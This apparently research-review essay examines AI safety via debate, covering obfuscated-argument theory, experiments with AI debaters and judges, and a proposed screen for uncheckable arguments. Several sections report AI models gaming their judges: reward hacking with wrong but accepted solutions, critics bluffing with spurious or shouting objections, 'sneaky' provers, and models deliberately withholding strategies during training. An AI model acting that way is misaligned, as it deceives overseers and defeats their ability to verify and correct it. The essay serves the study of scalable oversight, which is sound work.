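These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular question wrong. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* sub-claims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten, so the prover can use only a few at a time. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown, and researchers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good one.

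### What the stability condition excludes

The first guarantee requires the prover's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong. The conclusion can be certain to change only if the favorable studies have, on average, at least a 1-in-4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 10,000 steps, by contrast, fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, the proof is certain to fail even though each step has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, so ρ is 10,000.

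Prover-estimator debate therefore excludes true claims when the only arguments the prover can find for them are fragile. An honest prover with a correct but fragile proof can lose, because the estimator can assign slightly too low a probability to many steps at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters could put mathematical claims into a form that a computer can check, and use debate for claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That would leave out fragile cases that are not mathematical, such as legal contracts. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate used a contract as its main example because a single misplaced comma can cost millions.

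Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. This seems right, because the difficulty in the physics debates was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge who rejects both has not told them apart. But the protocol protects the judge from the dishonest ones, which matters more if a wrong answer could do serious harm.

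The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of an error in the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after the paper first appeared.

### Results from 2026

Judging a debate can take very little of the judge's time, so the difficulty lies elsewhere. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation made up of *s* elementary operations, the judge has to read at most log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, the other points to a wrong one, and the judge reads only its location and the three values involved. However, the paper assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent can always find the wrong result.

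A judge may not need a second debater if the argument is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong answers cannot change the result. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. They show that for robust arguments, the judge can instead question a single system and spot-check its answers. If up to 1 percent of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks. Much of their mathematics serves to make the system commit to its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check.

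They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because when the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. They propose making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. If each person is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. But this does not help if the people share a misconception. In Chen and colleagues' example of a legal contract, repeating questions about its clauses would not make the contract less fragile if a single bad clause can ruin it.

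In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the opponent object to fragility directly. Suppose the first debater claims that most of the published papers on a question support some view. If it says that two-thirds of them do, the opponent picks one of those papers at random. If the claim about the majority is false, the opponent has at least a 1-in-4 chance of picking one that doesn't support the view, for the same reason as in the drug example. If the first debater says that 50 out of 99 papers support the view, the opponent can point out that a single wrong paper would overturn the majority, and the first debater loses immediately.

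With three levels of such claims, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95 percent chance of catching it. Checking everything would mean looking at 99<sup>3</sup> final claims, nearly a million. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question, and the opponent's best strategy does not depend on what the first debater does. The opponent does not need to know which papers are wrong.

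Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking for it, one question at a time. Better rules alone are therefore unlikely to make debate work for fragile arguments. The opponent would need some other source of information, such as knowledge of the subject that suggests where the flaw might be. The proof does not rule this out, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use the opponent's own ability to solve the problem.

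Most of this theory describes debaters who already play well, but real systems have to learn how. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a very small language model in prover-estimator debate, but the training did not produce truthful reasoning. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study the learning problem mathematically. Their debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdicts, never the right answers. In some cases, debaters who try to beat each other can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to get informative verdicts make only a fixed number of mistakes.

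Lechner and colleagues also find that each error by a judge can lead to several by the debaters. For any number *d* greater than 1, they construct a problem on which cooperating debaters with a perfect judge can make at most *d* mistakes in total. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *d* × *k*. By contrast, a learner who is shown the answers, *k* of them corrupted, can keep its mistakes close to *k* in the long run. If *d* is 20 and the judge is wrong in 1 percent of debates, the debaters' error rate could be many times higher than 1 percent. These problems are worst cases built for the proof, and debates on ordinary questions may be less sensitive to the judge's mistakes.

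## Experiments with AI debaters and their judges

The theory of debate assumes a judge who can reliably assess a claim once it is small enough. To test real judges, researchers have had language models argue in front of people or weaker models, and counted how often the verdicts were correct. Some also screened part of what the debaters said, for example with a program that checks quotations. These experiments provide some evidence on whether judges decide better when they can check debaters' claims, but much less on whether judges notice when they can't check a claim.

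### Checking quotations by machine

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model debate questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, typically about 5,000 words long, but the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two possible answers, in three rounds of up to 150 words each. Whenever a debater quoted the story, a program searched the text for the exact words and labeled the quotation verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

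Human judges picked the right answer 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time (called consultancy), and 88 percent with AI debaters. Language models acting as judges scored 48, 54 and 76 percent in the same three conditions. The debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

To find out what the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model as judge. Compared with debates that allowed both arguments and quotations, the judge did worse when debaters could only argue and much better when they could only quote. The arguments mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer, presumably because a debater can explain a genuine quotation in a misleading way. This suggests that removing claims a judge can't check may help more than labeling them. Labels sometimes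 failed because model judges accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

A quotation can often settle a question about a short story. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without verification the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

### Questions with nothing to look up

Judges gained much less from debate when no text was hidden from them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and science. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

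Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this was an easy comparison because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Against the harder baseline of a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, though not as much as showing the judge the article. On the other tasks, it gave the judge little or no advantage. Quotations can supply the facts that a judge lacks about an unread story, but a judge who is weak at mathematics already has the whole problem and lacks the skill to solve it.

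When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge believed it equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When one debater could choose in a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Researchers can train a model to write arguments that are easier to check, instead of screening arguments. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve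 legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

Kirchner and colleagues then added a checker, a model trained with about a thousandth as much computation as the large model. They rewarded the large model for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new checker on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions, so that old tricks stopped working.

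After the model was trained to write checkable solutions, people could judge its helpful solutions as accurately as those it wrote before training. But the model's own accuracy improved only half as much as when it was trained for correctness alone. For example, if training for correctness alone raised a model's score from 50 to 80 percent, training for checkable solutions would raise it to 65 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

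The legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easier to check, may be avoidable. The experiments that found it made the model use the same text to solve the problem and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve the problem and a second translate the solution into a form that a weaker model can check. The translations were easier to follow and accuracy did not fall, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

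### Judges who check and judges who summarize

Even when an argument can be checked, the judge also has to make use of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from colored grids. One model proposed and defended a solution, and a critic, which could agree or disagree, commented on it. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the comments.

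The table compares these debates with consultancy, which has no critic. The gain is in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
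| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

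In the three successful pairs, the critic gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input that made the program fail. The judge approved fewer wrong solutions and did not reject noticeably more correct ones. In the other two pairs, the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge must treat the critic's statements as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize". Legal scholars draw a similar distinction between educating jurors and asking them to defer.

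However, the critics in the two unsuccessful pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a diligent judge would have gained little from them. Five pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

More argument did not help in any pair. In the successful pairs, the critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. Letting judges ask questions also seems to add little. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in a preliminary test with models. A judge who is allowed to ask for a checkable step may not know which step to ask for.

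### Critics that learn to bluff

In these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training makes the judge's job harder, because a debater can learn which bad arguments persuade the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

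Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but it also made the accuracy last through many more training steps. This matters because developers who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

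The judge was much worse at recognizing bad criticism. In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, though they also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. In both experiments, the judge had the solution and could have checked whether the alleged mistake was there.

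### People judging a recent model

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each person chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

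Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, and did not improve among those who questioned a single adviser. Even after the debate, people were only about 8 points more accurate than a coin toss. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment reached 88 percent, but they had weeks of practice and answered different questions, so the verified quotations may explain only part of the gap.

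Debate helped some model judges and hurt others. When the experimenters gave them no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, four other commercial models showed no significant change, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined the reasons people gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be right more often. This fits the idea that checkable claims help, but there were few explanations of each kind and some cases were easier than others.

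### Whether a real source supports the claim

Some recent systems screen evidence more strictly than Khan and colleagues did. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which ordinary code determines which findings count, and no model can override it. The code discards any assertion without an exact quotation from the source. A second model, the auditor, must then confirm that the quotations cover the whole claim and are consistent in what they show. The code accepts only direct or numerical inferences. If no finding passes, the system gives no verdict. This closely resembles a rule of admissibility, with the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim.

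*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a milder screen for detecting scam videos. A program marks each side's citations as verified or unverified, and the judge then decides whether the cited material justifies the conclusion.

That second decision is much harder to automate. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations and asked fourteen model configurations to find the errors. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations to the wrong case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions, because they tended to accept any page on the same topic. Robert Joiner's experts made a similar mistake in court when they cited real studies that did not support their conclusion, and a program that verifies quotations would not have caught it.

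### Judges who may decline to decide

A judge could also refuse to rule when unsure. When Khan and colleagues excluded human verdicts given with less than 75 percent confidence, the remaining 65 percent of verdicts were 94 percent accurate, compared with 88 percent for all verdicts. In 100 debates, this filter would discard about 8 of the 12 wrong verdicts and 27 of the 88 right ones.

Filtering verdicts by confidence worked less well for Carro and colleagues. Keeping only those with at least 85 percent confidence left 28 percent of the verdicts, and a quarter of those were wrong.

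A judge's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a claim can be checked. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied questions where the evidence on an essential point conflicts. The instructions allowed model judges to report the conflict, but the judges too often picked a side instead. A rule that discards only low-confidence verdicts would miss these cases.

A judge that can only accept or reject may treat a lack of evidence as a fault. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a model with only those two options reviewed an AI agent's actions before they took effect. In one test, it rejected 29 sound cases and gave missing or unsupportive evidence as the reason in 14 of them.

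Another option is to ask several judges and abstain when they disagree, but this works only if they vote before talking to each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of models decided whether computer code was correct. Before any discussion, a simple rule for overriding close votes made only correct changes. After one round of discussion, there were no close votes left to override. Most of the new agreement would have formed even if the models had not seen each other's arguments, so it was not evidence that the arguments had persuaded them.

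### Questions whose answers nobody knows

Experimenters have to know the right answer to score a verdict, which limits the questions they can use. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks that a program could grade. Kirchner and colleagues needed the answers for training as well as scoring. Mistakes in these tasks are therefore unusually easy to find with enough time or the right program.

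None of these experiments gave judges obfuscated arguments like the ones people built in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. The closest were the sneaky solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, which became subtler with training. People caught fewer of them, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws. The mistakes could still be found, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument. When GPT-4 checked the solutions in small portions, it still gave at least one portion of a typical wrong solution a very low score.

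The debaters may also have been more honest than future ones. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, and Elasky and colleagues let theirs say what they believed. But in their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed some models to behave badly, and found that training with a critic still made them more accurate. The experimenters could tell that the training had worked because the problems had known answers. On an unanswered research question, they would see only which debater had convinced the judge.

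## Could a judge of AI debaters screen arguments for checkability?

Researchers have tested whether judges reach better verdicts when they can check what debaters say, but they have seldom asked judges to reject arguments that cannot be checked. The courts' rules on expert testimony suggest how a judge of AI debaters might do this.

### The proposal

Under a checkability screen, the judge gives an argument no credit unless the debater offering it shows that someone would probably have found any flaw in it. The debater doesn't have to show that the argument is correct, just as a party offering expert testimony has to show only that the testimony is reliable. If opponents find 90 percent of the flaws in a certain kind of argument, an argument of that kind can pass the screen and still be wrong.

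The case for screening arguments comes from the physics debates run by Barnes and Christiano. They concluded that to supervise AI systems that make important decisions, people must either identify "some restricted class of arguments" whose flaws debaters reliably find, or learn to trust what a model has picked up from its training data without checking it through debate. A judge would enforce the restriction by screening each argument.

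Barnes returned to the problem in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the protocol of that name. A judge can keep out false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, much as a trial judge could keep out every false claim by excluding every expert. It is harder to pick out the long arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was. A screen requires the debater who offers an argument to prove that it is one of these.

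Most debate designs have no jury, so the judge would have to read an uncheckable argument and then disregard it. A separate model could screen arguments first, so that the judge never sees the excluded ones. This may work better than warning the judge, since some of Khan and colleagues' model judges relied on unverified quotations even when told not to.

### Testing

The nearest equivalent of *Daubert*'s testing factor is a feasible check whose result could count against the debater. Such checks are easier to run in an AI debate than in court, because a program can run code, search a document or redo a calculation in seconds. In a case like *Gabaldon*, where nobody had measured the space inside the car, a debate judge could tell the debater to run the missing test and report the result.

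An obfuscated argument can consist entirely of testable steps, so the judge needs to know both that the steps can be tested and how likely the available checks are to find a flaw.

One way to measure this is to plant flaws. Suppose a debater offers an argument with 200 steps. The organizers make 20 versions, each with one step altered so that the conclusion no longer follows, and give them to fresh copies of the opponent. If the opponent finds the altered step in 18 of them, its failure to find a flaw in the original is good evidence that the original is sound. If it finds only 2, that failure means little. (With only 20 trials the estimate is rough, and after 18 successes the true rate could still be as low as 70 percent.)

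Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants a flaw knows the step is false. A fairer test would use the invented problems with known answers that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes, where the subject allows them.

### Error rates

In a debate, the equivalent of an error rate is how often arguments of the same kind have led to wrong verdicts on questions with known answers. This rate is much easier to measure than the error rate of a method such as fingerprint comparison, because a developer can run thousands of debates before relying on any of them. If 300 debates on typical questions produce no wrong verdicts, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. A program can then exclude any kind of argument whose error rate is above a fixed threshold, so the judge does not need to understand error rates,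 as few state judges clearly did.

The drawback is that people mainly want debate for questions whose answers they don't know. Kenton and colleagues think methods like debate are most needed for tasks such as open-ended research and trade-offs between values. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a partial solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and see whether non-experts with AI help can do as well. This gives an error rate for questions too hard for the judge, but not for questions that experts can't answer either.

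In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau suggests something similar for matters of judgment. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge does not, and they argue about whether the proof uses some other theorem. The answer is known, but the judge has to rely on arguments about how a mathematician would naturally prove the theorem.

Somebody also has to decide which arguments count as the same kind. An argument that a drug is safe because it did not harm rats could count as an argument about drugs, an argument from animal studies or an argument from a lack of observed harm, and each category may have a different error rate. A debater who could choose would pick the category with the lowest error rate, so the organizers should set the categories in advance.

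### Peer review and general acceptance

The nearest equivalent to peer review is to have independent models attack the argument before the judge relies on it. Journal reviewers usually gain little by finding a mistake, while a debate critic can be trained to look for one. A critic matters because a lone adviser can hide things. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which judges questioned a single human adviser, and many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

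Making the critics independent is harder. A comment on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a 2026 post by Elasky and colleagues, points out that a critic from the same family of models as the judge may miss the same errors. Critics from other developers might notice different errors. But Irving argues in the discussion of prover-estimator debate that the opponent must know what the first debater knows, or the first debater can make arguments that the opponent cannot answer. Two copies of the same model meet this condition most easily. A screen would therefore need both a copy of the debater, which has the same knowledge, and outside models, which have different blind spots.

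Also, a critic's failure to find a flaw is informative only if the critic was trying to find one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), discusses models that deliberately avoid a high-reward strategy so that training does not reinforce it. For example, a model might never use a good counterargument because it does not want people to learn of it. UK AISI does not yet know how to rule this out. This is less of a problem in court, because the opposing party usually has its own money or freedom at stake.

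The equivalent of general acceptance is agreement among models, which is the weakest of the four. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that the Frye test is a poor fit for AI evidence because forensic AI has no single professional consensus, and a model's popularity is not scientific acceptance. Models trained on much the same text can also share a mistake, as handwriting examiners shared a belief in their untested method.

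Waiting for agreement can also keep out useful evidence. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) warns that peer review and general acceptance can be a barrier to expert evidence about algorithms while researchers still disagree about how to measure the algorithms' effects. It mentions a murder case in which general acceptance was at issue and prosecutors withdrew evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunshots with microphones. In a debate, the judge should give little weight to agreement among models but treat disagreement as a useful warning.

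Kozinski asked whether an expert had done the research before the lawsuit. A judge of AI debaters could similarly ask whether an argument matches the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. Barnes and Christiano considered using this test to spot obfuscated arguments, but an honest debater's argument may also fail it, since it has to be one the judge can follow.

### What a screen would gain and lose

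Suppose debaters offer 700 honest arguments and 300 dishonest ones, and that 40 percent of the honest arguments and 80 percent of the dishonest ones are uncheckable. If the judge excludes every uncheckable argument, 420 honest and 60 dishonest ones remain. The honest share rises from 70 to 87.5 percent, but the judge also excludes 280 honest arguments. If dishonest debaters then learn to pass the screen half the time, 150 of their arguments get through, and the honest share falls to about 74 percent.

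The opponent can still challenge the admitted arguments in the debate. Suppose the opponent exposes 90 percent of the dishonest arguments that really are checkable and none of the dishonest ones that aren't, and the judge never rejects an honest argument. The last two columns of the table show what remains after the debate.

| | Honest | Dishonest | Honest share | Dishonest after debate | Honest share after debate |
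|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 700 | 300 | 70% | 246 | 74% |
| Screen | 420 | 60 | 87.5% | 6 | 98.6% |
| Screen, after dishonest debaters adapt | 420 | 150 | 74% | 96 | 81% |

Debate alone removes only 54 of the 300 dishonest arguments, because most of them are uncheckable. The screen removes the uncheckable ones, and the opposing debater catches most of the rest. After the dishonest debaters adapt, 150 of their arguments pass the screen. Of these, 90 look checkable but are not, and the opposing debater exposes none of the 90.

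The screen raises the honest share of admitted arguments only if honest arguments pass more often than dishonest ones. In this example, honest arguments pass 60 percent of the time. If dishonest ones did too, the honest share would be 70 percent, the same as without the screen, and the judge would still lose 280 honest arguments.

Of the 520 arguments that the judge excludes at first, 280 (54 percent) are honest. If the judge would otherwise accept all of them, excluding them is worthwhile when the harm from accepting a dishonest argument is more than about 1.2 times the benefit of accepting an honest one (280 / 240). That is likely for a claim that a reactor design is safe, but not for a suggestion about which book to read. The percentages are invented, and the experiments with AI debaters do not provide good estimates of the real ones.

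### When honest arguments look obfuscated

A screen rejects long arguments, whether honest or obfuscated, unless the debater can show that a flaw would have come to light. It does not help a judge tell the two kinds apart, so the judge misses some true conclusions.

The loss may be smaller than the number of excluded arguments suggests, because a debater can try another argument for the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their honest prover needs only one stable way of breaking down a problem, meaning one that small errors cannot overturn. Training should push the prover toward it, because unstable ones lose on average. The plaintiffs in *Weisgram* did not get a second chance with better experts, but a debate judge can easily allow one. The judge has to limit the number of attempts, though, because a dishonest debater will use them too.

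Some true answers may have no checkable argument. Barnes gives the example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing translated examples. The model may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across millions of other sentences, but be unable to give a person a short argument for the translation. A screen would exclude such translations, however reliable they were.

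A judge could still admit some of it based on a test, as with the perfume tester in *Kumho Tire*. People who speak both languages could test the translator on sentences they understand. The judge would then rely on the model's record rather than its argument, and the record would have to come from similar sentences.

### When the judge cannot assess checkability

To decide whether someone would have found a flaw, a judge may need to understand the subject almost as well as the debaters do. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped weak judges only above a certain level of ability, and screening arguments may have a similar threshold.

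A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but noted that the honest debater may think the argument is obfuscated because, after working through many physics problems, they feel this approach will get messy. That instinct can be reliable, but the judge can't check it, so the second debate may get stuck for the same reason as the first.

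Even specialists misjudge how easily they would notice a mistake. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

A better solution is to plant flaws in arguments and count how many the opponent finds, instead of relying on the judge's impression. A judge who cannot follow an argument can still see that the opponent found 18 of 20. The judge must still decide whether the planted flaws resemble real ones, but the organizers can study that once for each kind of argument.

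An argument that draws on several pieces of evidence is robust only if their errors are independent. Suppose a debater cites three studies, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if they all used the same data. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could accurately tell if three pieces of evidence are independent, and leave the question open.

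### Who loses when nobody can tell

When nobody can tell whether an argument is sound, the side that offered it loses in court and in prover-estimator debate, but wins in the original form of debate.

Kenton and colleagues also make the task harder for the debater who proposes a solution by letting the critic see the solution before attacking it. They compare the ideal critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They do not mind if the critic lies, because they use only the proposed solution when they deploy the trained model.

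A default works well when one mistake is clearly worse than the other. If an AI proposes a change to a hospital's software and cannot show that the change is safe, the hospital can keep the old version. A question about which of two treatments is better has no such default. The wording of a question should not decide which debater has the burden of proof. If the debater who answers yes always has it, the same evidence could lead a judge to reject both "this drug is safe" and "this drug is dangerous".

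If the critic wins by default whenever the judge can't decide, the critic also has a reason to raise obscure objections until the judge gives up. The judge could screen objections too, but an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument may be able to say only that there is a mistake somewhere. *Celotex* suggests a compromise, since the company there only had to point out that evidence was missing. A critic could likewise point out that the debater has not shown the argument to be checkable, but if the critic alleges a specific flaw, the judge should be able to check it.

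### Debaters that learn to pass the screen

Kenton and colleagues expect a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, to find and exploit that source's flaws unless something prevents it. The critics in their study tried to point out specific mistakes, but they also wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

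Debaters trained against a checkability screen could learn similar tricks. They might attach many easy tests that have little to do with the conclusion, or arrange an argument so that planted flaws are obvious but real ones are hard to see.

More rounds of debate may help, but only if someone can find the flaw in an argument. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes experiments in which models produced several answers and researchers kept the ones the judge scored highest. This sometimes selected answers that exploited the judge's weaknesses, and adding rounds of debate reduced the problem. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that a weaker judge was exploited sooner, and that an extra round could make up for this.

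Developers could also keep some of the screen's checks out of training and use them only to decide whether to rely on the finished system. The debaters could not learn to exploit checks that never affected their reward, but they would also have no incentive to satisfy them. The best compromise is probably to train with some checks and audit with others.

In an audit, the developers would slip in arguments they know to be dishonest and record how many pass. A rise in the pass rate from 20 to 50 percent, as in the worked example, would be obvious after a few dozen audits. This is another advantage over the courts, since nobody sends fake experts into real trials to test the judge. But developers can plant only the kinds of dishonest argument they have thought of, and the debaters may invent others.

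### What to do with an uncheckable argument

Instead of excluding an uncheckable argument, the judge could admit it and give it less credit, as a jury may do with a weak expert. In the worked example, 70 percent of all arguments are honest but only 54 percent of the uncheckable ones are, so learning that an argument is uncheckable should make the judge less confident that it is honest. If the judge instead gives each uncheckable argument a little credit, a debater can sway the judge by offering twenty of them.

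Giving uncheckable arguments reduced credit makes more sense when the result of the decision will provide a check. If a debater recommends a cheap experiment for reasons nobody can verify, a 54 percent chance that the reasons are honest may be good enough, because the result will show whether the recommendation was useful.

The judge could also abstain. Unlike a trial judge, a developer can discard a debate or refer the question to a person. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the aim as a human judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes. But if developers discard every hard question during training and then use the system to answer hard questions, they leave the most important cases unsupervised.

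Abstention can also reward debaters for being confusing. Suppose a debater gets 1 point for winning, −1 for losing and 0 if the judge abstains. A debater with a 20 percent chance of winning expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so it would do better to confuse the judge into abstaining. To prevent this, the judge could treat an uncheckable argument as a loss for whoever made it, but deduct only 0.2 points if a debater admits at the start that it cannot support its answer. A debater would then do better to admit this whenever its chance of winning was below 40 percent, since at 40 percent it expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points from debating. The developer would have to set the penalty for admitting this carefully, because a high one would encourage bluffing and a low one would encourage debaters to give up on questions they could have answered.

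The remaining option is to use debate only for kinds of question on which debaters reliably find flaws. This restriction is harder to exploit than a screen for individual arguments, because debaters choose their arguments but not the questions. It also makes error rates more useful, since the developer can measure them separately for each kind of question. But debate would then be unavailable for many of the decisions people most want help with.

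UK AISI combines this approach with a strict default. Its plan covers an AI system that does AI research inside a company, in a data center with no outside connection. The plan excludes questions that involve value judgments. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. Next, a version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses it only if it passes every time.

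Suppose each debate has a 30 percent chance of exposing a false paper and a 5 percent chance of rejecting a sound one, independently of the others. Ten debates would expose about 97 percent of the false papers but would also reject about 40 percent of the sound ones. But if neither debater can find a paper's flaw, the tenth debate is no more likely to expose it than the first. Repeating the debate therefore does not remove the need to show that debaters can find the flaws in such papers.

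When a mistake would have serious consequences, the best policy seems to be to limit debate to suitable questions and exclude uncheckable arguments from those debates. Even the people proposing these limits find it hard to say which questions are suitable. UK AISI wants to keep to subjects on which people have less systematic bias, and it designed its plan for research on making AI safe. But Irving, who helped write the plan, remarked in the discussion of prover-estimator debate that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work," which suggests that people may be biased on this subject too.
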